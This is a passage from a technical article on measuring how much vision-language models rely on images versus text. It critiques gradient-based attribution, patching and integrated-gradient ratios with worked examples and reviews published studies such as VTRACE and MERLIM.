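[*P*(*ỹ* | *x*, patched) − *P*(*ỹ* | *x*)] / [*P*(*ỹ* | *x̃*) − *P*(*ỹ* | *x*)].

Suppose "three" has a probability of 0.02 with the two-dog photograph and 0.92 with the three-dog photograph. If a patch raises the probability to 0.65, the score is (0.65 − 0.02)/(0.92 − 0.02) = 0.70. A high score shows that the copied vectors carry information that can change the answer. Patching all image tokens before the first layer is the same as swapping the photograph. Patching at later layers shows where the information has gone.

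Salazar and colleagues patched the question's tokens at every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, so the image tokens carried the first picture while the question's tokens carried whatever they had absorbed from the second. In a separate test, they left the vectors unchanged and blocked attention at every layer, either from the last token to the image or from the question's tokens to the image. The table shows the results, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

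| Task | Images | Answers following the patched text | Last token can't attend to image | Question can't attend to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | Synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognising an object | Photographs | 3.3% | +1.4 | −2.7 |
| Relation of two objects | Synthetic | 98.0% | 0.0 | −10.5 |
| Relation of two objects | Photographs | 91.4% | −1.5 | −34.9 |
| Position in the picture | Synthetic | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
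| Position in the picture | Photographs | 89.9% | +3.6 | −18.3 |

For object recognition, the answer followed the image tokens almost every time, so the last token seems to read the object directly from them. Yet blocking this route did not impair recognition, because the question's tokens also contained enough information to identify the object. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photograph with noise and inserted the question's vectors from the clean run, the model still recognised 81.9% of the objects.

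Salazar and colleagues conclude that ablation can reveal what a model could do, rather than what it normally does. An analyst who only blocked attention from the last token would have decided that this route was irrelevant to recognition, while one who only patched would have missed that the model has an alternative route. The routes also depend on the prompt. Patching the question's tokens had a substantial effect on recognition when the prompt listed the possible answers, but no effect without the list.

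In these results, when a question is about relations between objects, information from the photograph moves to the question's tokens in the middle layers. After that, patching the image tokens no longer changes the answer. An attribution ratio computed at a deeper layer would attribute to the text what the model got from the photograph, because the vectors at the text positions no longer contain only text. To compare the influence of the photograph with that of the question, the analyst should change the input.

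The score itself can also be misleading. In the noise test on synthetic position questions, the restoration score was only 0.08, even though the model ranked the correct position highest among the four permitted answers in every case. The correct word had a low probability because the model gave higher probabilities to words such as "center", which were not permitted answers.

Shanbhag and colleagues patched vectors between layers of PaliGemma-3B instead of between pictures. They copied vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17 and measured how far the output diverged from normal. The divergence averaged 34.23 for text positions and 0.20 for image positions. They see this as evidence that image tokens barely change, while text needs processing throughout the model.

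But the text positions included those where the model generates its answer. Overwriting them discards the nearly finished prediction, so a huge divergence is to be expected. The image patch left those positions intact and could affect the output only through attention in the last layers. A fairer comparison would patch only the question's tokens. Even then, the result would be weak evidence about reliance on the image, since the copied vectors come from the same picture.

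### Attribution patching needs real patches as a check

Patching every token separately is expensive. For 600 tokens and 32 layers, it takes 19,200 runs for each pair of inputs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If *h* is the original vector, *h̃* the vector from the other run and *g* the gradient of the output at *h*, the estimated change is

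(*h̃* − *h*) · *g*.

This is a linear estimate of the effect of a change that may be large. As with gradient × input, a change of units cancels out, which is an advantage over the gradient norm. The difference *h̃* − *h* also usually has a component at right angles to *h*, so normalisation doesn't make the estimate zero.

Normalisation still causes errors. In the earlier two-token example, the model divides each vector by its length and takes the dot product with (0, 1). The image vector is (48, 36), with length 60, and its gradient is (−0.008, 0.0107). Suppose the patch points along (1, 0). The real change is −0.6 whatever the patch's length, because the model removes the length. The estimate does depend on it:

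| Length of the inserted vector | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.048 | −0.6 |
| 60 | −0.48 | −0.6 |
| 600 | −4.8 | −0.6 |

Because *g* is at right angles to *h*, *h* drops out and the estimate equals *h̃* · *g*, which is proportional to the length of *h̃*. A few image tokens with very long vectors could dominate the image's total without having an unusual effect on the answer. Text has the same problem, but its vectors vary less in length.

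The method can also miss important tokens entirely. In this example, the gradient is zero at a vector that points along (0, 1), so the estimate is zero even for a patch that would lower the output by 1. Summing the estimates for many tokens also leaves out redundancy and interaction, because each estimate is calculated with all other tokens held fixed.

An analyst should therefore run actual patches for a sample of tokens and layers and compare the results with the estimates. The sample should include tokens with estimates near zero, because checking only the highest estimates would reveal effects that the gradient overestimated but not those it underestimated. The analyst should also check image and text tokens separately, because an error that affects one modality more than the other changes the ratio even if the overall correlation between estimated and measured effects is high. Patching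 all image tokens together, and then all text tokens, takes only two more runs per pair and tests the totals used to calculate the ratio.

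## Repairing the scores

Causal tests need many model runs to show much about single tokens, so gradient scores remain useful at that level of detail. Several repairs reduce the effect of vector length on these scores. The table shows these repairs applied to the earlier example, in which an image vector of length 60 and a text vector of length 1 each receive an update of length 1 before normalisation. The last row gives the replacement test.

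| Score | Image | Text | Image share (absolute values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.0135 | 0.700 | 2% |
| Gradient × input | 0.0135 | 0.495 | 3% |
| Gradient norm × vector norm | 0.810 | 0.700 | 54% |
| Sum of absolute elementwise products | 0.774 | 0.495 | 61% |
| Gradient × input at the normalised copy | 0.587 | −0.141 | 81% |
| Gradient × input with the divisor held constant | 0.600 | 0.424 | 59% |
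| Drop in output when the direction is replaced | 0.600 | 0.306 | 66% |

Every repair comes much closer to the replacement test than the two unrepaired scores do. Their order here is specific to the example.

### Multiplying by the vector's length

The product ‖*x*‖‖*g*‖ gives the largest change in output from a step of a fixed fraction of the vector's length, such as 1%. The 1/‖*x*‖ that normalisation puts into the gradient cancels out of this product. A change of units such as Gemma's also cancels, but only if the analyst takes both norms at the same point in the model.

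The matching repair for Fisher information multiplies the trace by ‖*x*‖². In the earlier example with equally influential tokens, the image's trace of 0.0000316 becomes 0.114, the same as the text's.

This repair treats a 1% change in an image token as equivalent to a 1% change in a text token. If image tokens naturally vary by a smaller fraction of their length, the repair overstates their scores. The covariance Σ in ½ tr(*F*Σ) addresses this problem. The product also has no sign and remains zero wherever the gradient is zero.

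Summing the absolute elementwise products, |*x*₁*g*₁| + |*x*₂*g*₂| + …, removes the same two scale effects. The sum lies between the absolute value of gradient × input and ‖*x*‖‖*g*‖, but its position in that range depends on the coordinates. If the entries of both vectors behave like independent, normally distributed numbers, the sum is about 64% of ‖*x*‖‖*g*‖.

A single very large entry in a token's vector *x* lowers the sum of absolute products, Σ|*xᵢgᵢ*|, relative to ‖*x*‖‖*g*‖. If that entry holds 99% of the vector's squared length, the other entries together have only a tenth of the vector's length. Normalisation makes the gradient *g* perpendicular to *x*, so the large entry's own product is also small, and the sum falls to about 6% of ‖*x*‖‖*g*‖. Image tokens with massive activations could therefore lose most of their score if it is computed as the sum, but keep it if it is computed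 as ‖*x*‖‖*g*‖.

### Taking gradients after normalisation

RMSNorm rescales every token's vector to about the same length before applying its learned gains, so an analyst can avoid the scale gap by taking gradients at the normalised copies. But each copy includes the token's updates as well as its original vector. In the table, the text token's copy scores −0.141 because the update lowers the output by more than the original vector raises it. In a real model, an update at a text position may also carry information from the image.

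A normalised copy's gradient covers only the route through its own sublayer, while the original vector continues along the main path. In PaliGemma-3B, attention from the last position to the image peaks at layer 16. Gradients at the first layer's copies would leave out what the original image vectors contribute directly to layer 16. Gradients at layer 16 would include that contribution, but by then the text vectors have changed too. The first token's large gradients are also most extreme in the normalised copies.

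### Treating the divisor as a constant

The detach rule treats the normalising factor *r* as a constant in the backward pass and leaves the model's output unchanged. The gradient becomes *Dp*/*r*, without the projection that removes the component along *x*. For a token that passes through one normalisation, gradient × input then equals *y* · *p*, the score at the normalised copy, instead of collapsing to zero.

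When the model adds updates first, the rule scores them separately from the original vectors. In the table's example, the original image and text vectors get 0.600 and 0.424, and their updates get −0.013 and −0.566. The four scores add up to the output, 0.445. The rule also gives a score of 1 to the earlier text vector along (0, 1), whose ordinary gradient is zero. That score is the amount the output would lose if the vector turned to (1, 0).

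The detached gradient is still divided by *r*, so its norm remains small for long vectors, and detaching repairs only the dot product with *x*. That score also describes a slightly different model, one with a fixed divisor, where halving a vector would halve its contribution. In the real model, the output would stay the same.

Ali and colleagues proposed the rule for LayerNorm together with a second rule that treats attention weights as constants. Implementing both only requires calling PyTorch's "detach" function in the right places and then computing ordinary gradient × input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that a similar rule works for RMSNorm.

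Ali and colleagues compared the rules separately and together in the earlier ranking test, which adds words or image regions in order of their scores. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for four of their nine datasets (higher is better).

| Held constant | Movie reviews (SST-2) | Emotion in tweets | Molecules (BACE) | Digits (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
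| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Normalising factor | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

Holding both constant gave the best result on all nine datasets, and holding the normalising factor constant accounts for most of the improvement in these four. The totals also followed the models' outputs much more closely than ordinary gradient × input totals did. Ali and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps between totals and outputs to constant terms in the linear layers.

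The attention rule holds attention weights fixed, so tokens get no credit for their queries or keys. This affects comparisons between image and text. If the question "How many dogs are there?" leads the model to attend to the patches that show dogs, the patches get credit for the content they supply, but the question gets none for directing attention to them. An analyst who only wants to remove the effect of vector length can hold the normalising factor constant without applying the attention rule.

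### Does the detach rule improve patching estimates?

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of real patches, so it offers a second test. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces those gradients with coefficients from relevance propagation. The method uses the two rules above, treats part of each activation function as constant, and halves the gradients where two computed values are multiplied. The halving addresses double counting, so in the earlier product 2 × 3 = 6, each number gets 3 instead of 6.

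The estimates were compared with real patches on 100 pairs of prompts in which a model has to work out who receives an object. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for the new method. The new method did better across all eight language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) has since used the same approach.

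Because the method applies several rules at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that normalisation was the main factor. It compared GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm and a control with ordinary fine-tuning. Attribution patching on the main path was about equally accurate in all three, which suggests that the errors come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

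That experiment used a smaller model and different internal vectors, so both findings can be right. Both also cover only text, where the vectors in the two runs probably have similar lengths. Normalisation could have little effect on accuracy within text and still distort a comparison with image tokens whose vectors are dozens of times as long.

No published test seems to isolate the detach rule's effect on an image-to-text ratio. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) does sum relevance separately for perceptual and text tokens. It then adjusts the model during generation to move relevance towards the perceptual tokens. If the propagation rules understate the relevance of those tokens, the adjustment will start from a share that is too low.

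### Integrated gradients

Completeness follows from the way integrated gradients move along their path. At a point a fraction *α* of the way from the baseline to the input, the output changes at the rate

d*f*/d*α* = Σ (*x*ₜ − *b*ₜ) · *g*ₜ(*α*), summed over all tokens *t*.

Averaging each token's term from *α* = 0 to 1 gives that token's score, and the scores add up to the total change in output, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). A change of units cancels out, as it does in gradient × input. Normalisation no longer removes the total, because the path covers the whole change rather than just the slope at the end.

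Vector length can still distort the calculation when the path has too few steps. For example, a token might have a zero baseline and affect the output only through one RMSNorm, with *ε* = 0.00001 and 4,096 entries. As the vector grows from zero, the RMSNorm output makes about 90% of its rise before the vector reaches length 0.42, then stays nearly flat. That 90% takes up the first 42% of the path for a text token of length 1, but only the first 1% for an image token of length 40.

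If the analyst computes gradients at the midpoints of eight equal steps, the text token gets almost exactly its correct score, but the image token gets about 1.4% of its correct score. The analyst can detect such an error by comparing the sum of all signed scores with *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*). Using a padding vector as the baseline in an image position doesn't avoid the error. If the padding vector has length 1 and is at right angles to an image token of length 60, the mixture turns halfway towards the image token within the first 1.6% of the path.

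### Baselines that mean different things

A black image avoids that sudden turn if its tokens have lengths typical of image tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for object recognition because it is a valid input with no objects in it, though they note that random noise also qualifies. But black pixels get no attribution because they match the baseline (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). In a vision-language model, the encoder mixes information between patches, so the token for a patch of a black dog may not score exactly zero, but the baseline could still understate its contribution.

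Text needs a different baseline, and padding isn't neutral either. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline at which the model's output is near zero. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a language model's output on sequences of only padding tokens or only mask tokens, which stand for missing words in some models' training. At a length of 100 tokens, the output was 1.12 for padding and 0.07 for masks. Models that generate text usually have no mask token, so the mask baseline is often unavailable.

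*DocXEval* (2026) tested combinations of baselines on LayoutLMv3, a document model that takes words, their positions and an image of the page. It averaged each baseline's effect on performance over all combinations of baselines for the other inputs. Among the image baselines, a mean image affected performance least, and among the text baselines, mask tokens did. For position, zeros had less effect than padding. As in the replacement tests, a small effect may just mean that the baseline keeps useful information.

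When image and text have separate baselines, the choice of baseline can change the split between them even if the model and input stay the same. Suppose a logit is the sum of an image part and a text part. The photograph contributes 3, a black picture 2 and a grey picture 0, while the question contributes 3 and padding 0. With padding as the text baseline and the black picture as the image baseline, integrated gradients give the image 1 and the text 3, so the image share is 25%. With the grey picture instead, both get 3 and the share is 50%. Both results satisfy completeness.

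*Real Images, Worse Judgments* used a black picture and padding to examine how Qwen2.5-VL rated the concreteness of the word "nature" from 1 to 5. People's average rating was 2.92. The model's rating was 3 with a white picture or random noise, and 5 with either of two real images. The image's share of attribution was 0.2% for the white picture, 4.5% for noise, and 7.8% and 9.9% for the real images.

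The paper takes the rise as evidence of greater reliance on the image. The change in the answer is stronger evidence, because the model gave a different rating when only the picture changed. An image share below 10% gives little indication that changing the picture could change the rating. The shares are also calculated for different outputs, the logit of "3" in the first two cases and of "5" in the others, and they come from a single word and prompt.

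Taking absolute values adds another problem, because random errors no longer cancel. Suppose every token's true score is zero and the calculation adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The signed totals will be near zero, but the absolute values will average about 0.008 per token. They add up to about 4.6 for 576 image tokens and 0.24 for 30 text tokens, so the image's share is 95%. Reporting the positive and negative totals separately for each modality keeps this cancellation visible.

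### Adding up the scores

Even if token scores were perfectly comparable, we would still have to choose how to combine them, for example by summing or averaging. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, and *When Vision Becomes Text* (Ou, Song et al., 2026) puts the usual number of text tokens in its prompts at about 30. If every token has the same score, the image-to-text ratio is about 19 to 1 for sums (a 95% image share) and 1 to 1 for means (a 50% share).

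A third option for gradient norms is to compare the joint norm of each group of tokens. The gradient with respect to all image tokens is one long vector, whose norm is the square root of the sum of the squared token norms. If all tokens have equal scores, the joint norms for 576 image tokens and 30 text tokens have a ratio of √(576/30), or about 4.4 to 1.

The right way to combine token scores depends on the claim. Sums suit signed scores that satisfy completeness, because each total is then part of a change in output. A mean describes a typical token but doesn't measure the image's total contribution. The joint norm gives the largest effect of a small step that can move all tokens of one kind at once. Removing the scale effect from this norm requires first multiplying each token's gradient by the length of that token's vector.

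The number of image tokens is also partly a design decision. Ou and colleagues developed a way to discard image tokens while the model runs. With only 64 of the 576 image tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 96.0% of its performance, averaged over eight benchmarks. If the scores of the remaining tokens stayed the same, the ratio of sums would fall from 19 to about 2, although the model would perform almost as well. The remaining scores might rise, so the analyst would have to measure them.

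The text total depends on which tokens are counted as text. Chat models surround the user's question with a template of system instructions and role markers. Suppose 576 image tokens score 0.01 each and 30 question tokens score 0.1 each. The image's share of the sum is 66%. Adding 40 template tokens that score 0.1 each lowers it to 45%. If one of those 40 is the first token in the sequence and scores 4 instead of 0.1, the share falls to 35%.

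All three calculations use the same photograph and question. Reporting the image, the question, the template and the first token as separate groups shows which group produces a high text share. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* keeps the template unchanged in its baseline, which largely excludes the template from the scores. This is reasonable when the claim concerns the user's question, but the resulting shares aren't comparable with shares that count the template as text.

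### VTRACE

*Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026) presents VTRACE, a different approach to the imbalance between image and text. The paper compares joint rankings of image and text tokens and finds that existing methods place relevant image patches too low. In one example, a model correctly counts two dogs, but the earlier methods IFR and FlashTrace put no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Much of the ranking consists of answer letters, punctuation and words from the question.

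These two methods trace how information moves through the model's layers and tokens without using gradients, so shrinking gradients can't explain their low image scores. One likely cause is that the answer gets much of its visual information from the model's written reasoning. In an analysis of where an answer's credit goes, the image received only 0.7% of the credit through direct links, 1.6% when paths with up to two links were included, 6.2% with up to eight links, and 8.5% with all paths.

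VTRACE starts from the vector that each token contributes through an attention head and subtracts the mean vector of its modality:

*f̃*ᵢ = *f*ᵢ − (mean of *f* over input tokens of the same modality).

It then measures how well the remainder aligns with each later token's update, weights the result by attention, and keeps only positive values. A matrix calculation sums all direct and indirect paths from each input token to the answer.

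Subtracting the mean removes whatever all image tokens have in common, which might otherwise dominate their scores, but it doesn't make image and text tokens equally large. Suppose three image tokens contribute (5, 1), (5, −1) and (5, 0). Their mean is (5, 0), and the remainders are (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). If the shared component encodes that the whole picture is red, the subtraction removes the evidence for the answer "red".

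### Rescaling to a measured share

The final step sets the balance between image and text. VTRACE applies the Shapley split to the drops in log-probability for the image, the question and both, with padding as the replacement, and so gets an image share *s*. If *U*ᵢ and *U*ₜ are the raw totals for image and text, it multiplies every image score by

*λ* = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] × (*U*ₜ/*U*ᵢ).

If the raw scores total 2 for the image and 38 for the text, the image has 5% of the total. If the image's measured share is 25%, the factor for its scores is (0.25/0.75) × (38/2) = 6.33. Multiplying the image scores by this factor raises their total to 12.67 while the text total stays at 38, so the image now has 25%.

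The final ratio thus comes entirely from the replacement test. Raw totals of 20 and 20 would have given a factor of 0.33 and the same final share of 25%. The token scores determine only how tokens compare within each modality. An analyst who needs just the ratio can report the three drops and skip the attribution.

The formula fails when a contribution is negative. In the earlier case where the image contributes −0.5 and the text 6.5, raw totals of 2 and 38 would give a factor of −1.46, which would reverse the sign of every image score. VTRACE keeps the original scores instead of rescaling them if either contribution or either raw total is zero or negative, so the image's share for that prompt would be the raw 5%. An average over many prompts can mix measured shares with raw ones, so it should come with the number of prompts that were not rescaled.

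### How VTRACE performed

*Tracing the Evidence* compares VTRACE with seven other attribution methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, mainly using Qwen3-VL-8B. The deletion test removes tokens in up to 20 groups, highest scores first, and records the likelihood of the original response. The insertion test starts with all tokens removed and restores them in the same order. The result of each test is the area under its likelihood curve. A good ranking gives a low value for deletion and a high one for insertion.

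VTRACE had the best result in all 24 comparisons on Qwen3-VL-8B, which covered the insertion and deletion tests on each benchmark, for image tokens alone and for image and text tokens together. When image and text tokens were ranked together, it improved on the best other method for each benchmark by an average of 7.1% on insertion and 18.0% on deletion. For image tokens alone, the improvements were 6.8% and 9.3%. On three other models, it had the best result in 33 of 36 comparisons and narrowly lost the other three.

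Most of the improvement doesn't come from rescaling, as the paper's ablation shows:

| Version | Joint insertion (higher is better) | Joint deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full VTRACE | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without subtracting the mean | 0.599 | 0.200 |
| Without indirect paths | 0.470 | 0.273 |
| Without rescaling | 0.602 | 0.200 |

Rescaling can't change the order of the image tokens among themselves, so it has no effect on the image-only results. Its modest effect on the joint ranking is weak evidence about whether the 25% in the worked example would be the right share, since these curves depend only on the order of the tokens. A second measure in the paper also compares the size of the scores with the change in likelihood. VTRACE's advantage was larger on this measure, at 18.4% for joint insertion and 29.6% for joint deletion, but the ablation doesn't include it.

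If the evaluation used the same replacements as the rescaling, VTRACE's score would partly reflect how well it reproduced its own measurement. The two share only the replacement for question tokens, which is padding. For the image, the rescaling also uses padding, but the evaluation blurs regions of the picture and runs the vision encoder again. Blurring keeps part of the picture's content, so it may remove less of the image's contribution than padding does.

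Both procedures also keep the response's written reasoning fixed, so if that reasoning repeats information from the image, the image's measured share can fall without lowering VTRACE's test results. An analyst could test the share more independently by calibrating with padding, then swapping in other photographs and questions and letting the model write its reasoning again.

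## Judging a ratio and deciding whether to keep it

Even a repaired score can give the wrong balance between image and text, and many published ratios come from unrepaired scores. An analyst can test a ratio by rescaling the image vectors, measuring at another point in the model, moving the answer from the image to the text, and running a replacement test on the same items. The first three checks can show that a ratio is wrong, but only agreement with the replacement test supports it.

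### Rescaling the image vectors

The analyst multiplies every image token by the same factor, such as 0.5, at the language model's input and runs the model again. If the ratio changes far more than the output does, the ratio depends more on vector length than on how the model uses the image.

The table applies this check to the earlier example, in which an image vector of length 60 and a text vector of length 1 each receive an update of length 1. All ratios are image to text.

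| | Image length 60 | Image length 30 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.445 | 0.432 | −3% |
| Drop when the image's direction is replaced | 0.600 | 0.599 | under 1% |
| Ratio of gradient norms | 0.019 | 0.039 | doubles |
| Ratio of gradient × input | 0.027 | 0.055 | doubles |
| Ratio of Fisher traces | 0.00037 | 0.0015 | quadruples |
| Ratio of gradient norm × vector norm | 1.16 | 1.17 | +1% |

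Halving the image vector barely changes the effect of replacing it, so a good ratio should barely change either. Only the ratio computed from gradient norm × vector norm meets this requirement.

If the output depends linearly on the image vector, however, gradient × input correctly falls as the vector gets shorter. The analyst should therefore also repeat the replacement test at the new length.

A large change in length can make the model process the image differently, as Ngnawé and colleagues found when they scaled part of a picture to a tenth of its length. If the output changes a lot, a factor closer to 1 is better. With a factor of 0.9, a gradient-norm ratio that depends only on length still rises by 11%, which is easy to detect because the calculation involves no sampling.

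A ratio can pass this check and still be wrong. If an image vector already points in the direction that raises the output most, its gradient is zero, whatever the vector's length.

### Measuring at another point in the model

Before combining an image with text, the model represents the image as several sets of vectors, including the encoder's output, the projector's output and the language model's input. A claim about the image shouldn't depend on which set the analyst takes gradients with respect to.

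Gradient norms usually fail this check. In Qwen2.5-VL, image vectors have a mean length of about 3,484 before the projector and 57 after it. If the projector only shrank the vectors, the image's gradient norm would be 61 times smaller before the projector than after it. The text gradients would stay the same, so the image-to-text ratio would also be 61 times smaller, even though the model and its answer had not changed. A real projector also changes the vectors' directions, so the actual factor will differ.

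The total of gradient × input is the same before and after a linear projector without bias terms. If the projector contains a normalisation layer, the total before that layer is close to zero. Integrated gradients give the same total before and after the projector if both calculations use the same baseline picture and question. The split between image and text can still change, because a nonlinear projector turns a straight path between two sets of encoder outputs into a curved one.

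The comparison is fair only before the language model's first attention layer, because from that layer on, text positions can contain information from the image.

### Moving the answer from the image to the text

If a ratio measures reliance, the image's share should rise when the answer is only in the image and fall when it is only in the text. *Generalizing from SIMPLE to HARD Visual Reasoning* (Park, Panigrahi et al., 2025) introduces tasks that suit this check. In one, a model reads out the numbers between two cells of a table, which it receives either as a picture or as LaTeX code. The task and the correct answer are the same in both versions.

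To check an attribution ratio, the analyst could add an unrelated table in the other format to each prompt, so that both prompts contain similar numbers of image and text tokens. If the image's share is 12% when the right table is in the picture and 11% when it is in the code, the ratio barely depends on where the answer is. If the shares are 12% and 2%, the ratio changes in the right direction, but the 12% is still hard to interpret. Even when the answer is in the picture, the share shouldn't be 100%, because the model also needs the written instruction.

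An analyst checking a ratio should use only tables that the model reads correctly in both formats, because a model can perform much worse in one than in the other. After Park and colleagues trained a model on short picture tables, it solved only 20% of the long ones, compared with 80% when they trained and tested it on code. They call this gap in performance of 60 percentage points a modality imbalance, and they measured it without attribution.

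An image may affect the model's answer even when the question seems to need only text. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* asked for ratings of words shown with incidental pictures, and the pictures still changed the ratings. Swapping the picture for another shows whether the model ignores it.

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) is a precedent for using cases with a known answer. It tested attribution methods on image models whose reasoning was known, such as a model that predicts 1 only if two boxes are both present. The methods did reasonably well when the reasoning was simple, but when it was complex, they produced attributions that looked the same for models that reasoned differently. The test set should therefore also include questions that require combining image and text.

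### Comparing the ratio with a replacement test

For the last check, the analyst computes the ratio and the three replacement drops (image, text and both) for the same prompts and answers, then compares both the order of the prompts and the size of the shares.

A high rank correlation with replacement tests does not show that gradient ratios are the right size. Suppose replacement tests give image-to-text ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2 for three prompts, and gradients give 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05. The rank correlation is 1, but every gradient ratio is 40 times too small. You could still use the gradient ratios to find the prompt that depends most on its image, but they would suggest that text dominates in all three prompts when it does so only in the first.

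If the ratio and the replacement test agree on the order but not the sizes, the ratio can help choose prompts for further testing. If they agree on neither, the ratio isn't useful for these prompts. If they agree on both, the replacement test has already answered the question and should be the main result.

A rank correlation from a small number of prompts is imprecise. When the true correlation is near zero, the standard error is about 0.14 with 50 prompts and 0.07 with 200. The analyst should also compare the attribution method with a random ranking, since a random choice can perform almost as well.

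### Language bias in MERLIM

In *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023) used gradients to argue that vision-language models favour language. For each token of an answer, they traced the gradient of the highest logit back to the input and calculated what share of the total went to the image, the question and the answer so far.

| Tokens counted | Image tokens | Question tokens | Image share | Question share | Answer share |
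|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, all | 575 | 52 | 27.68% | 44.75% | 28.67% |
| LLaVA-1.5, top ten | 10 | 10 | 11.47% | 53.28% | 36.68% |
| InstructBLIP, all | 32 | 10 | 24.89% | 47.45% | 29.04% |
| InstructBLIP, top ten | 10 | 10 | 19.98% | 52.01% | 29.41% |

The rows add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because the first answer token has no earlier ones to include in the average. Villa and colleagues conclude that the language models prioritise language over visual tokens, and that this leads to hallucinations. They don't report vector lengths or correct for them, and they don't say how they combined the gradient's entries into one number.

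Without rerunning anything, a reader can calculate how large a scale effect would reverse the conclusion. In LLaVA-1.5, the question and the earlier answer together receive 73.42%, 2.65 times the image's share. If vector length lowers the image's gradients by more than that factor, correcting for it gives the image the larger share. For InstructBLIP, the factor is 3.07.

Li and colleagues measured a 37-fold scale gap in LLaVA-1.5. If the shares come from gradient norms and the full gap applies, the corrected image share is about 93%. If updates inside the model reduce the effect to a factor of 12, the share is about 82%. Both figures assume that every image token has the average length, so neither is a good estimate of reliance. But they show that the original image share of 27.68% can't establish a language bias in this model.

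Li and colleagues didn't measure InstructBLIP's gap. The four models they did measure all have gaps above 3.07, but InstructBLIP uses a different module to turn an image into 32 tokens. No one can attribute its low image share to scale without first measuring its vector lengths.

The ratio also depends on how Villa and colleagues group the tokens. If a model has already written "two dogs", the gradients of later outputs with respect to those words count as language, although the information may have come from the photograph.

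Villa and colleagues' benchmark also includes a causal test. They used an image-editing model to remove one object at a time from photographs, producing 31,373 edited images. They then measured precision, the fraction of the objects a model names that are in the picture. When an edit removed the only object of its category, the precision of the five best models fell by 8.05% on average. Villa and colleagues take this fall as a sign that models keep naming objects that are no longer there.

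Some of that fall would occur even if a model responded perfectly to the edit. Suppose it names ten objects and five are present, a precision of 50%. If the edit removes one of the five and the model stops naming it, precision falls to four out of nine, or 44%. If the model keeps naming it, precision falls to four out of ten, or 40%. Counting how often the removed object remains in the answer would distinguish the two cases.

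A test without images gives better evidence of language bias. The language model FlanT5xl answered yes-or-no questions about relations between objects, with "do not know" as a third option. When the false questions paired objects at random, 69.47% of its yes-or-no answers were correct. When the false questions were plausible, 54.65% were correct, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model could therefore infer some answers from the wording alone when the pairings were random. Vision-language models could do the same, so Villa and colleagues may be partly right about language bias even though their gradient shares don't show it.

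### One word and four pictures

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* also reports an image share, but its main experiment is a replacement test. The attribution covers one word, one prompt and four pictures in Qwen2.5-VL. For each picture, the paper gives the predicted rating, its error and the image's share of the absolute integrated gradients. A reader would also need the difference between the sum of the signed attributions and the actual change in the logit to know whether eight integration steps were enough.

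The replacement test keeps the word and prompts the same and changes the picture. It covers more than 2,000 words for each of two rating tasks and averages the ratings over five prompts. For 954 abstract words, photographs made Qwen2.5-VL's concreteness ratings less accurate, and a photograph retrieved for the right word did more harm than one retrieved for a different word. The model's typical error on the five-point scale was 0.765 without an image, 0.803 with a white image, 0.782 with random noise, 0.924 with a photograph for a different word and 1.069 with one for the right word.

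The paper also compared the models with people on a second scale, which measures how easily a word brings an image to mind. People rated a word 0.05 points higher with a photograph that annotators had judged unrelated to it than with a white image, while Qwen2.5-VL rated it 0.44 points higher. This supports the paper's claim that the models overuse incidental pictures, and it doesn't depend on the attribution.

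The image shares add little to this result. Noise had a larger share than the white picture, but the white picture raised the concreteness error over all words more, from 0.984 to 1.085, while noise raised it to 1.022. The shares are for a single word, so they needn't match errors averaged over all words. A white picture may also produce tokens similar to those of the black baseline, in which case its share would be small even if adding any picture at all affected the model.

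### Rankings within an image

Some uses of gradients avoid the scale gap because they compare only tokens of one kind, such as the patches of an image. A constant factor between image and text doesn't change how the patches rank.

Differences in vector length within one modality can still affect a ranking of tokens. Image token vectors in LLaVA-1.5 have lengths from about 10 to 1,000, so two equally important patches could have gradient norms that differ by a factor of 100. Multiplying each gradient norm by its token's vector length reduces this problem.

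*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Oliveira Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) compared integrated gradients with a causal method in four navigation models. These models receive camera images and a written route, and choose movements such as "forward" or "left". The causal method blurs parts of the image or changes words, then measures how far the predicted path moves and turns. Human annotators marked the important image regions at 200 decision points. The table shows how much of each method's highest-scoring area lay inside those regions.

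| Model | Top 1%, interventions | Top 1%, integrated gradients | Top 50%, interventions | Top 50%, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorrectNav | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| AwareVLN | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| DualVLN | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| NaVILA | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.37 |

Interventions matched the annotations better than gradients did at the top of the ranking, but this advantage disappeared when the top half of the image was included. Oliveira Makowski and colleagues suggest that the gradients weaken as they pass back through the network. But a model may rely on something that people consider irrelevant, and an accurate attribution would then score badly. The comparison therefore measures agreement with human judgement rather than with the model's use of the image.

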